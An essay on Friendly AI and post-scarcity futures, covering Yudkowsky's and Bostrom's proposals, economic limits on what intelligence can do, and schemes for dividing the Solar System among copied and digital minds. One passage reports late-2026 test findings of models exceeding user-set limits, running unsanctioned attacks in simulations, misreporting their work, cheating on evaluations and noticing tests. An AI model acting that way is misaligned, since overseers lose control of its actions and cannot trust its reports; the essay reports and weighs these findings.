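# Friendly AI and post-scarcity futures: what it would take to let people choose their way of life

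## What the idea is and where it came from

Friendly AI and post-scarcity futures are the subject of loosely related proposals, most of them made after 2000, about how people could live once a superintelligent AI exists and shares their interests. All of these proposals must address what would still determine how people live if an AI could design any medicine, machine or institution. Today a large part of the answer is ignorance. Doctors do not know how to cure most dementias, and a thousand people who would like to found a town on their own principles do not know how to keep it solvent. Without that ignorance, how people live would depend on what they want and on the limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. Most writers on the subject hope that people would then choose among many kinds of society, some of them in virtual worlds, instead of staying in the one their parents lived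 in.

### The terms

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds at almost everything, including original science, practical wisdom and social skills. By this definition, Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, was not a superintelligence, because it could only play chess. Bostrom also excluded corporations and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not integrated enough to count as one intellect, and nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

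In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2001) distinguished two grades of superintelligence. The weak grade thinks as humans do but enormously faster, so it could finish a century of legal drafting in days and still make the mistakes a human lawyer makes. The strong grade differs from a person roughly as a person differs from a chimpanzee.

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for a self-improving AI whose goals stay beneficial to people as it grows more capable. He ruled out safeguards that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would outgrow them. He gave the example of a planet whose two political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents but disagree about which side would lead to fewer. A Friendly AI controlling traffic would find out which side is safer and direct the cars accordingly. Few real disputes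 are purely factual, and Yudkowsky admitted that he could think of no interesting issue that people had argued entirely as a question of fact. An AI can settle the factual part of a dispute about how to live and still leave much of the dispute unresolved.

A binding constraint is the limit that people have to relax before they can achieve more; relaxing any other limit changes nothing. If a bakery's only oven is always full, hiring another baker will not produce more bread. These proposals rest on the claim that intelligence is the binding constraint on a great many human problems. In 2001, for example, commercial labs would already make DNA to order and use it to produce proteins. Yudkowsky argued that anyone clever enough to solve protein folding (how a chain of amino acids takes its shape) could therefore have nanotechnology, machinery on the scale of molecules, about as fast as the labs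 could deliver. Programs have since become very good at predicting protein shapes, but that nanotechnology has not arrived. This does not refute him, because designing a working machine out of proteins is harder than predicting a protein's shape, but it does suggest that relaxing one binding constraint often exposes another.

Post-scarcity is a condition in which the goods that meet human needs are abundant enough to be free or nearly free. Tap water in a rich city comes close, because people drink it without thinking about the price. Things that people want but don't need can stay scarce, so a flat overlooking the river in the same city may still cost more every year.

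A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, either copied from a human brain or made new. Yudkowsky described one way to do the copying, which is called uploading. A microscopic robot enters the brain, studies a single neuron until it can predict the neuron's outputs, and then takes over its job. It does the same for every other neuron until the person's mind is running on new hardware, without the person ever losing consciousness. Bostrom pointed out that once one digital mind exists, another copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware. Nobody has uploaded a human being. People dispute whether an uploaded mind would be conscious or would be the same person, and describing the procedure doesn't settle the question.

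### One blueprint or many

Writers have used the word "utopia" for two different things. Plato's *Republic* and Thomas More's *Utopia* each describe a single society in some detail and leave the reader to judge whether it would be good to live there. Other writers describe conditions under which people could pursue different ways of life, and say as little as possible about which ones they would choose. The best-known philosophical version is Robert Nozick's framework for utopias, from 1974. Under this kind of arrangement, whoever maintains the framework enforces basic safety rules and keeps people free to come and go, but lets each community decide how to live.

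The case for having many societies with different rules is partly that people differ and partly that designers make mistakes. If an AI imposes one blueprint and the blueprint is wrong, everybody lives with the error. Bostrom worried that a superintelligence might bring about a future that people would now judge desirable but that turned out to be a "false utopia", having irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. Many different societies are less likely to all lose the same thing at the same time, and people in one can look at another and notice what they lack.

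But a set of conditions is also a blueprint, though a less detailed one. Somebody has to decide what the shared rules forbid, whether a child counts as having chosen her parents' community, and how many resources each person starts with. A devout community that believes unbelief ruins souls will not regard the freedom to leave as neutral. A mistake in the shared rules would also affect every community, so variety gives no protection against it. The many-blueprints view is convincing about how much a central designer should leave alone, but it still needs an account of what everyone would have in common, which is the subject of most of the hard questions in this literature.

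### The line from 2001

Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001 through the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Most of the document is about how to design an AI's goals, with a few pages near the end describing a good future. His short summary of Friendliness included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". The word "involuntary" means that someone who wants to run ultramarathons, or to grow old and die, may do so. In his longer definition, a Friendly AI does what people ask so long as the request hurts nobody else or alters only what is their own.

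He had strong views about which choices were good. He thought pain unnecessary for growth, suspected that people who disagreed had been living on Earth too long, and hoped for lives with no fixed end, in which people kept becoming more intelligent and stronger in personality. But he did not want the AI simply to adopt these views. It would need to understand philosophy well enough to work out whether he or his opponents were badly wrong, or whether that did not matter because such decisions belong to individuals. He borrowed an acquaintance's word, "pedestrians", for people who would decline the new technology when they could have it. He wrote that pedestrians are slow, but they have rights, and you can't just run them over. It seemed fair to him that they should have the Earth if enough of them wanted to stay behind.

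Respect for individual wills needs a limit where those wills conflict. Yudkowsky thought it likely that a Friendly AI would enforce that limit by acting as an operating system for the whole solar system, which he called the Sysop Scenario. He did not make this part of the definition of Friendliness, though. Whether it was a good idea depended on its consequences, and he thought the AI should judge those, not its programmers. This is odd for utopian writing, because he says what he would like and why, but leaves the decision to a machine that nobody has built. He avoids imposing a single blueprint, but the whole outcome then depends on whether the machine really is Friendly.

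Two years later Bostrom set out what such a machine could provide. A superintelligence might be the last invention humans ever need to make, he argued, because it would do research better than they can, and it would probably develop quickly any technology they can already foresee. He listed eight:

- very powerful computers;
- advanced weapons, probably able to disarm a nuclear power safely;
- space travel, including interstellar probes that copy themselves;
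- an end to ageing and disease;
- fine control over human mood, emotion and motivation;
- uploading;
- the revival of cryonics patients, people whose bodies others have frozen in the hope of later repair;
- fully realistic virtual reality.

Bostrom presented all eight as applications of mature molecular manufacturing, a technology for building things with molecular precision that did not exist then and still does not. If it proves impossible or slow to develop, some of the eight will have to be achieved another way. Even if all eight are achieved, people will still have to decide how to live. Control over motivation makes that decision harder, because people who can adjust their own desires can also change which life they want.

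The same essay describes two ways the project could fail. The builders might give the AI the goal of serving only themselves, or a well-meaning team might mistakenly give it a goal that leads it to turn the Earth into paperclip factories. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that people would minimise the overall risk by building superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible. Advanced nanotechnology would bring its own dangers of war and terrorism, and a superintelligence built first could help people through them. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive its dangers without that help and then face the risks of superintelligence as well. This argument works only if care is enough to make the first superintelligence friendly.

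Over the next two decades that condition took over much of the discussion. People who worried about superintelligence wrote mainly about surviving it, and those who worked on policy had a further reason to leave out uploads and virtual worlds, because these topics made them look odd. The priority was sensible, since people have to survive to choose among societies. But the future can still go wrong if everyone survives, as in Bostrom's false utopia. Since 2024 more writers have asked what success would look like. In *Deep Utopia*, published that year, Bostrom asks what people would do when nothing needs doing. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future.

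### The premise, and how far off it is

These proposals depend entirely on the AI being capable and sharing human interests. A capable AI would not necessarily share them. Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only goal is to serve humanity, or in one whose only goal is to make paperclips. Because people's own interests differ in some ways, "shares human interests" has to mean that the AI gives weight to what is good for people generally and does not work only for its owners. It cannot mean that the AI has found an answer everyone already agrees on.

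The AI systems of late 2026 do not meet the premise, although the capability half is getting closer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* relates that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in September that its researchers got 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own. That is a lot of help, but it falls short of outdoing the best people in every field. Shared interests are further off. Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had meant to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, internal tests found the model better at completing complex tasks, but worse at staying within the limits users set and less reliable in explaining what it had done. The UK's AI Security Institute had already found similar conduct in GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps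 GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in the institute's simulations, the model completed an unsanctioned attack through other people's software in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it cautioned that awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced some of the behaviour. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes the company's own safety report, which rates the model about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests (tests of whether an AI's aims and conduct match what people intend) but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its accounts of its work. An independent comparison by the startup Gray Swan was more favourable. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps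 Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to score well at a rate of 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios, the lowest of any model, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so at 62.8 per cent. The low rate is encouraging, but it calls for some caution because OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra notices when someone is testing it.

Bostrom argued that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will stay friendly. Someone whose top goal is your good will not choose to become a person who wants to hurt you, because that would be a bad result by their current goal. He called the point elementary but attached a condition, that the AI have a definite and clearly identified top goal, and he advised builders to give it one. Training shapes the conduct of the models of 2026, but nobody can inspect one and identify a top goal. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's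 release over deceptive behavior* describes OpenAI's remedy for the model's faults as looking for the root cause and then training with rewards for correct behaviour. That may well work on the faults that testers catch, but it does not supply the explicit goal that Bostrom's argument requires. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a September essay quoted by The Next Web that he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. On that view, the two parts of Bostrom's 2003 advice, great care and all possible speed, now conflict.

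## What stays scarce when intelligence is abundant

If people build a superintelligence that shares human interests, what it can do for them will depend on how much of what they want can be achieved by thinking alone. In a bakery whose only oven is always full, hiring another baker adds no output, so economists would say that the marginal return to bakers is zero. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposed judging intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has an interest in concluding that it helps a lot, but much of his framework is a list of reasons it may help less.

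### What more intelligence cannot hurry

Amodei imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work ten to a hundred times faster than a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He doubts both that it would transform the world within days and that it would add very little, and he names five things that would limit it.

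Even with abundant intelligence, research has to wait for physical processes. Cells take days to grow in a dish, studies of a treatment's long-term effects can take decades, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Intelligence can save time by finding another way to learn the same thing, such as studying cells in a dish instead of live animals. But Amodei thinks a project such as curing cancer may take some minimum amount of time that more intelligence can't reduce.

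Missing data is a similar obstacle. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might do little better until someone built a bigger accelerator. A superintelligence could help build it, so this limit can also be overcome, but only as fast as the accelerator can be built.

Intelligence helps much less with intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Another ten days would require measurements a thousand times more precise again.

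Human institutions are the fourth limit. An AI could design a better system of clinical trials, or help people set up a jurisdiction with less bureaucracy. But an AI that shares human interests would not break laws or hurt people to save time, so institutions would change only as fast as people agreed to change them. Amodei regards many institutional constraints as inefficient or harmful, citing nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as inventions that regulation or misplaced fear held back. Some constraints deserve to stay, though, such as a village's decision not to use new machines, which a Friendly AI is supposed to respect.

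Physical law never yields. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei still expects more intelligence to speed up biology greatly. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a tool for measuring or altering living things. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at ten times the rate or more, partly because people could have made some of them sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a component of bacterial immune systems, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. This is good evidence that a lack of ingenuity held them back. But a list of successes leaves out the clever ideas that experiments refuted, so it probably makes ingenuity look more decisive than it is.

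Amodei also imagines AIs only somewhat cleverer than the best people. A commenter in the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, on the forum LessWrong, objects that he gives no argument for progress stopping there, when later AIs might be radically smarter, faster and more numerous. Amodei partly answers this in a footnote. He thinks AI will probably build better AI, but with less effect than people might imagine, because the marginal returns to intelligence decrease. The strength of this answer depends on how quickly they decrease.

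### A ceiling, or none

Let I stand for intelligence and K for everything else that production needs, such as laboratories, land, energy and people willing to take part in trials. Y is output. If I and K complement each other, so that each is of little use without the other, a simple formula is

Y = 2IK / (I + K).

If they substitute for each other, so that more of one makes up for less of the other, a simple formula is

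Y = I + K.

In the table, K stays at 1 while intelligence (I) grows. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which output is the square root of I times K.

| Intelligence (I) | Complements: 2IK/(I + K) | Intermediate: √(IK) | Substitutes: I + K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 31.6 | 1,001 |

With complements, output equals 2K multiplied by I/(I + K). That fraction is always less than one, so output never reaches 2 when K is 1. At I = 100, doubling intelligence raises output from 1.98 to 1.99, while doubling K raises it to 3.92, so K is the binding constraint. With substitutes, each unit of intelligence adds as much as the one before, so output has no ceiling. The intermediate case has no ceiling either, but a hundred times more intelligence yields only ten times more output.

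Economists measure how readily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is 1/2 in the formula for complements, 1 in the intermediate case and infinite in the sum. Whenever σ is below 1, increasing I alone can raise output only up to a ceiling. If I and K start out equal and carry equal weight, that ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times the starting output, which is 1.35 when σ is 0.3, 8 when it is 0.75, and 512 when it is 0.9. A 512-fold increase is so large that people would hardly notice the limit. So even if intelligence and physical inputs are shown to be complements, we can't tell how much the ceiling matters without measuring σ.

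### What economists expect

AI researchers and company heads expect much more growth from AI than economists do. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes this largely to economists' belief in "weak links", essential tasks that limit production however well everything else goes. For example, Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

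Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, worked out how much weak links matter. They treat the economy as a set of tasks, all of them necessary. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Setting both s and σ to 1/2 gives 2, the ceiling in the table. Software is about 2 per cent of GDP, so infinitely productive software would add about 2 per cent to output when σ is 1/2. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive tasks, roughly those a remote worker could do at a computer, at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, infinite productivity in those tasks would add only about 19 per cent to output (their draft gives 18). With σ at 0.75, it would multiply output by almost 3.4.

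These calculations assume that the list of automated tasks stays fixed. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines take over more tasks every year, including research tasks. If machines keep improving at the rate they have in American private business since 1950, incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be at today's growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. Infinite income is a sign that something is missing from the model, which includes machines, workers and ideas but not land or a limited supply of energy. Jones and Tonetti's draft is preliminary, and they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in which years, a step they call heroic.

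The weak links they have in mind are things people do, such as helping a dementia patient through a confused night or running a kindergarten class. A superintelligence with good robots might do many of these. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) therefore predicts that most weak links left after 2030 will have little to do with human labour and be more like limits on energy. That seems the better guess for a world with superintelligence.

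Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy in a way that fits this guess, separating intelligence tasks, which people can do remotely, from physical ones. A cook, for example, needs a kitchen as well as a recipe, and Kording and Marinescu know of no recipe that dramatically improves how much people enjoy their food. If the two kinds of work are complements, extra intelligence adds less and less to output, however fast AI grows. If the two are substitutes, output can keep rising even if physical production does not. Kording and Marinescu assume complements in their main scenario, but they took the elasticity of substitution from estimates for machines and workers in manufacturing, not from measurements of AI.

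Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research, using data on staff and computing power at four leading labs from 2014 to 2024. When they treated computing power as the second input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make staff and computing power strong substitutes. When they instead used the number of experiments a lab could run at the scale of its largest models, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking without extra experiments achieves nothing. The data are too weak to show which estimate is right, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, and the paper assumes that every lab split its computing between research and training as OpenAI reportedly did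 in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists other possible shortages, including training data and the computing power needed for training, so intelligence may become abundant more slowly than these proposals assume.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) appears to describe the case with no ceiling. It supposes that computers can do all valuable work, and shows that output then becomes proportional to computing power plus human labour, with the labour valued at the computing it saves. This sum adds machines to people, whereas Y = I + K adds intelligence to the physical world. Restrepo's "compute" already includes the energy that machines need for physical work. Output grows exactly as fast as this bundle of computing and energy, which Restrepo assumes grows without bound. He discloses that he sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.

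*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) falls between these positions. It models research with an elasticity of 1 and gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of spending on research and development. If the physical inputs stayed fixed, a hundred times more thinking would raise the combined research input about 25-fold. But the paper also predicts an "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained expansion of physical production, in which those inputs would not stay fixed for long.

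Much of the disagreement is about how long K stays fixed. Thinking alone probably cannot raise the output of physical goods without limit. But an AI that can direct the building of robots, power stations and laboratories also raises K, and each increase raises the limit on output. Over a long enough period, people are limited by the things nobody can make more of.

### Why scarcity never quite ends

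*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) argues that even a great deal of growth would not abolish scarcity. To an economist, a good is scarce if its price is above zero, however plentiful it is. A price above zero means that using the good, or what went into it, for one purpose leaves less for another. A hundred million dollars can train an AI system or relieve hunger in Africa. A society a thousand times richer could do both, but it would then have larger projects competing for larger sums. Nor can everything become cheap at once, because a good is cheap only relative to other goods. If robots become cheaper relative to houses, for example, a house is worth more robots than before.

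Korinek has called "post-scarcity" a misnomer, according to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of one of his talks. But his argument is compatible with post-scarcity in the narrower sense that covers only the goods that meet human needs. It also depends on someone continuing to want more than there is. Nobody pays for ordinary air, and if everyone's wants were modest, many other things could become free too. But a few people with very large ambitions would be enough to keep a price on energy, and a superintelligence would make those ambitions much easier to act on.

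Only things that industry cannot reproduce would keep their price. When Korinek wrote, a leading AI chip cost around $60,000, and he was certain that the same computing power would be much cheaper within a few years. Some goods are scarce only because of patents and copyrights, and legislators could end that scarcity. Land would stay scarce because neither laws nor factories can add to the Earth's surface.

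### Energy, matter and computing

Korinek suggests that matter, or equivalently energy, may eventually be the only thing that nobody can make more of. Virtual substitutes would help a great deal, since thousands of people could each have a virtual palace without using up any marble. But virtual palaces need computing power, which takes energy. Physics sets a tiny minimum for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

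Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, and that total computing capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Today's computers together would then match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, and far-future computers could match at least 10³⁶. These numbers are very rough, and matching a brain's speed is not the same as running a mind. Still, they suggest that a population of today's size would eventually have more computing power than it could use. Scarcity would return if people made enough digital minds to use it all, so any plan for dividing resources has to address who may create new people.

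### Land and originals

Skyscrapers let more people use the same land, and Korinek thinks machines may eventually settle beyond Earth. Virtual places would ease the shortage of land further for many purposes. Someone who wants to swim and lie in the sun might be content with a virtual beach, if virtual goods can be as good as real ones, which people dispute. A virtual copy would not satisfy a family that wants the farm where its grandparents are buried, or two religions that claim the same hill. They want one particular place because of what happened there, and even an exact copy has a different history.

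A perfect copy of the *Mona Lisa* gives a viewer everything the eye can take in, but people still care which one Leonardo painted. Korinek thinks this is partly because an original confers status. Status can't be the only reason, because people also treasure a dead friend's worthless watch. A virtual substitute for goods like these will satisfy people who care only about how the object looks or what it does, but not those who want the object itself.

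### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in 1976 for a good whose value depends on others having less of it. Rank is the clearest case. In a group of n people without ties, the average rank is (n + 1)/2 whatever anyone does. If an AI trained everyone in the group to play chess brilliantly, just as many of them would rank below average as before.

Experiments described in Imas's *What will be scarce?* suggest that people would still want some things partly because others lack them, even if they were comfortable and had no one to impress. Imas and Kristof Madarasz offered people a product and told some of them that a random subset of participants would not be able to get it. Those who were told this were willing to pay roughly twice as much. Participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off, and the exclusion was random, so it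 was not a sign of quality. In later work with Graelin Mandel, a human-made art print gained 44 per cent in value from being the only copy, while an AI-generated one gained 21 per cent. These experiments involved modest purchases in today's economy, and people who had grown up with abundance might respond differently.

Virtual worlds could make winning less scarce by adding more contests, each with its own champion. Somebody who is tenth in a small game she loves may not care how she would do in a large one. But this wouldn't help people who want to win a contest that everyone watches, because attention is scarce too. A simulated crowd of admiring losers would satisfy only a champion who didn't know, or didn't mind, that nobody was there, and if the crowd's members did have feelings, they would be people who had lost.

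### The attention and love of particular people

Economists disagree about whether people will still want care from other people once machines provide it better. Korinek expects some clients to prefer a human therapist because only a human can authentically share their pain, although he thinks this demand may shrink as AI improves. Restrepo asks whether anyone would insist on a human when an AI that matches the best therapists is available at any hour and never tires. Imas thinks people will still want human service, and he cites Starbucks, which had been replacing staff with automation and then went back to hiring more baristas per shop. He expects people to spend more on it as they grow richer. A reply below his essay, apparently by the economist Philip Trammell, makes the strong objection that people are hundreds of times richer than they were in the Dark Ages and still spend almost none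 of their income on human performers, presumably because inventors kept giving them other things to buy.

The attention of one particular person is scarcer than services that many different people could provide. A week has 168 hours, so if 300 people each want an hour alone with the same woman every week, at least 132 of them will go without, even if she never sleeps. If people could copy minds, a copy of her might have the time, but the copy would have wishes of her own and might prefer to do something else.

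Love is scarce for another reason: the person who gives it has to be free not to. An AI that altered someone's feelings to suit an admirer would be ignoring the interests of the person it altered. A virtual companion might do very well for someone who is lonely and wants company, but it wouldn't help a man who wants his brother to forgive him.

### What people could choose, and what they could not

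Abundance would make possible any way of life that depends only on things people can produce more of. A person could stop working for wages, study for fifty years, or live as a farmer without fearing a bad harvest. A thousand people who wanted to found a town on their own principles could have the buildings, the power supply and a plan that kept it solvent, but they might not get the site they wanted.

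Abundance would not guarantee people the neighbours they want. Someone who wants to live among devout neighbours, or in a village where everybody has known her since she was born, needs others who want the same, and a Friendly AI would not force anyone to join her. A few thousand people around the world who share an unusual way of life might find it easier to live together than they do now, because distance and money would no longer keep them apart. But abundance might also weaken a village that most of its young people want to leave, since they could do so more easily.

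Some wishes would stay as hard to grant as they are today. A superintelligence could help one person win a championship, own an original painting or live on a disputed hill, but someone else would then have to go without.

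## How resources would be shared, and who may create new people

An economy that can produce almost anything does not help a person who has no claim on what it produces. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs distinguished formal freedom from real freedom. A person has formal freedom to do something if nobody may stop her, and real freedom if she also has the means to do it. A bus driver who would like to spend ten years learning Sanskrit has the formal freedom to do so, but he lacks the real freedom if he has to keep working to pay his rent. People could choose among many kinds of society only if they had real freedom, which depends on what each of them owns.

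Van Parijs concluded that a just society would pay everyone the highest unconditional income it could sustain. Critics object that this lets some people live off other people's work. John Rawls thought that someone who surfs all day off Malibu should find a way to support himself. The objection is much weaker if machines do the work, because then nobody has to work to support the surfer. But once people can copy themselves, it becomes hard to define who counts as "everyone".

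### An equal share of the Solar System

In 2001, Yudkowsky described how a Friendly AI might offer every living person a choice between staying on Earth and uploading with a six-billionth of the Solar System (the world then had about six billion people). He was answering the worry that only the rich would benefit, and wrote that a superintelligent Friendly AI with nanotechnology "doesn't care how many green pieces of paper you own".

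Dividing the Solar System's mass of about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms equally would give each person about 3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, roughly a third of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. Nearly all of it would be gas in the Sun. If people left the Sun shining and divided its light instead, each would have about 3,000 times the power that all of humanity uses now.

These shares would shrink if the AI divided everything again whenever someone new came into existence. A woman who turned herself into six billion people would then hold half of the Solar System between her and her copies, and everyone else's share would halve. Others would have to copy themselves just to keep up. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity might clone itself into abject poverty within three subjective seconds, and he suggested two rules to prevent it. The AI would divide the Solar System's mass once, among the people alive at the time, and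 keep track of property from then on. Anyone who created a new citizen would also have to give them a Minimum Living Space, which is enough matter, energy and computing power to live on.

Tracking property protects everyone else, because a woman who makes copies of herself has to support them out of her own share. It doesn't protect the copies, so the scheme also needs the Minimum Living Space. Suppose her share is worth a billion Minimum Living Spaces. She gives half of it to a copy of herself, then both do the same, and so on.

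| Doublings | People | Allotments each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 977,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 954 |
| 29 | 536,870,912 | 1.86 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 0.93 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 0.0009 |

Thirty doublings use up the share, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. Ten more would leave each person with less than a thousandth of what she needs. If copying takes an hour, all forty doublings take less than two days. A share a thousand times larger would last only ten doublings longer.

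Yudkowsky allowed that the rule might be unnecessary, because new computing power might become available faster than anyone could copy themselves. That could be true for a while, but not indefinitely. The speed of light limits expansion, so the volume of space people can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Doubling the time gives them at most eight times as much matter, whereas a population that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty. The nearest stars are more than four light years away, so a probe could not bring anything back in under eight years. In that time, a person and her copies could double their number about 3,000 times if they all copied themselves daily.

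He also left the size of the allotment open. It might be enough to run a mind at full speed until the end of the universe, or only until mining probes returned from Alpha Centauri, in which case a newcomer's survival would depend on the probes.

### Later generations, stayers and AIs

The division is equal only among people alive on the day it happens. A child born a minute later would get only what her parents gave her, which might be a billionth of a full share. The AI could hold back part of the Solar System for people not yet born, but if every newcomer could claim some of it, people would again gain by making newcomers. Any rule must, to some extent, either leave children dependent on what their parents have or make everyone give up resources when other people choose to have children.

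A person who copies herself exactly has some reason to be generous, because both resulting people will remember owning the whole share. Someone who designs a new mind has no such reason and might give it the bare minimum. The new citizen could live and make most choices freely, but she could not have a child without first earning or receiving a second allotment.

People who make no copies keep their full shares however fast their neighbours multiply, but they may lose political power. If every citizen has a vote, the copiers' descendants will soon outnumber them and can vote to divide the Solar System again. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) predicts that in any world of competing digital minds without strong rules, those who want more resources will get more and spread, until most of the population wants more and has used up whatever there was. He thinks a more cooperative world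 might need a powerful single government that severely limits freedom. Property rules would stop copiers from taking what belongs to others, but would not stop the desire to copy from becoming more common.

Hutter also expects people to value life less once copying is easy, as they do in games that let them start again. He imagines someone trying a dangerous sport because restoring yesterday's backup would lose only one bad day. This forecast about attitudes does not show that a copied person matters less. A Minimum Living Space would work against this change in attitude, because creators would have to give up something substantial for each new life.

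Under Yudkowsky's offer, people who stay on Earth could get far less than people who upload. He would leave them the planet if they made up at least as large a fraction of humanity as the Earth does of the Solar System's mass. That fraction is about three millionths, so 18,000 people out of six billion would have been enough. If a billion stayed and their claim extended only to the Earth, each would have less than a fifty-thousandth of an uploader's share. Most of them might not care, since someone who lives by farming has no use for part of the Sun's mass. But the smaller share would limit what their grandchildren could do if they chose differently. His footnote on property divides the mass among everyone, which suggests that people who stay could keep full shares. That rule would be better, because nobody would have to give up nearly all of their share to remain human.

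The initial division includes only humans, so AIs with interests of their own get nothing. If some AIs at the time can suffer or have plans for their lives, the scheme treats them as part of the property. Giving each AI an equal share would be difficult too, because a company could run a million copies of a model the day before the division and claim a million shares.

### Minds that gain more from each resource

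An equal division also assumes that people benefit about equally from what they get. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that this may not hold for digital minds. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and list nine ways to make one.

Some of the nine ways digital minds could gain more well-being from resources than humans do depend only on cost and speed. If the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A mind on fast hardware might also live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Other ways depend on what well-being is. If it is pleasure, engineers might create minds with pleasures as intense as the worst human pain. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution had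 less reason to produce such intense pleasure than such intense pain, because an animal can lose its whole future by staying in a fire for a few moments, and no single meal offers as much. If well-being is getting what one wants, engineers could create a mind that wants only for there to be at least fourteen stars. That mind would be content for as long as the galaxy lasts, but most people will doubt that its contentment gives it a claim on their property. It is harder to dismiss the claim of a mind that loves its friends, works for decades on things it cares about and needs a hundredth of the energy a human does.

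A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate how much a single digital mind could gain with how many such minds there could be. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual who gains more than any human, but the first reason they give is that digital minds could become very numerous. A Minimum Living Space deals fairly well with numbers, because whoever creates the minds has to provide for them, but it doesn't resolve the case of a single existing mind that would gain a thousand times more from your share than you do.

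A strict utilitarian would give such minds everything and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Few people accept this, but Shulman and Bostrom show that ordinary principles would also harm humans. If a state pays an equal basic income to all its citizens, including digital ones, and lets them reproduce freely, the payment will fall below what a human needs to survive. If the state tries to benefit everyone equally instead, it will give a digital mind another year of life before giving a human another day. To avoid both results, it has to favour humans or restrict reproduction.

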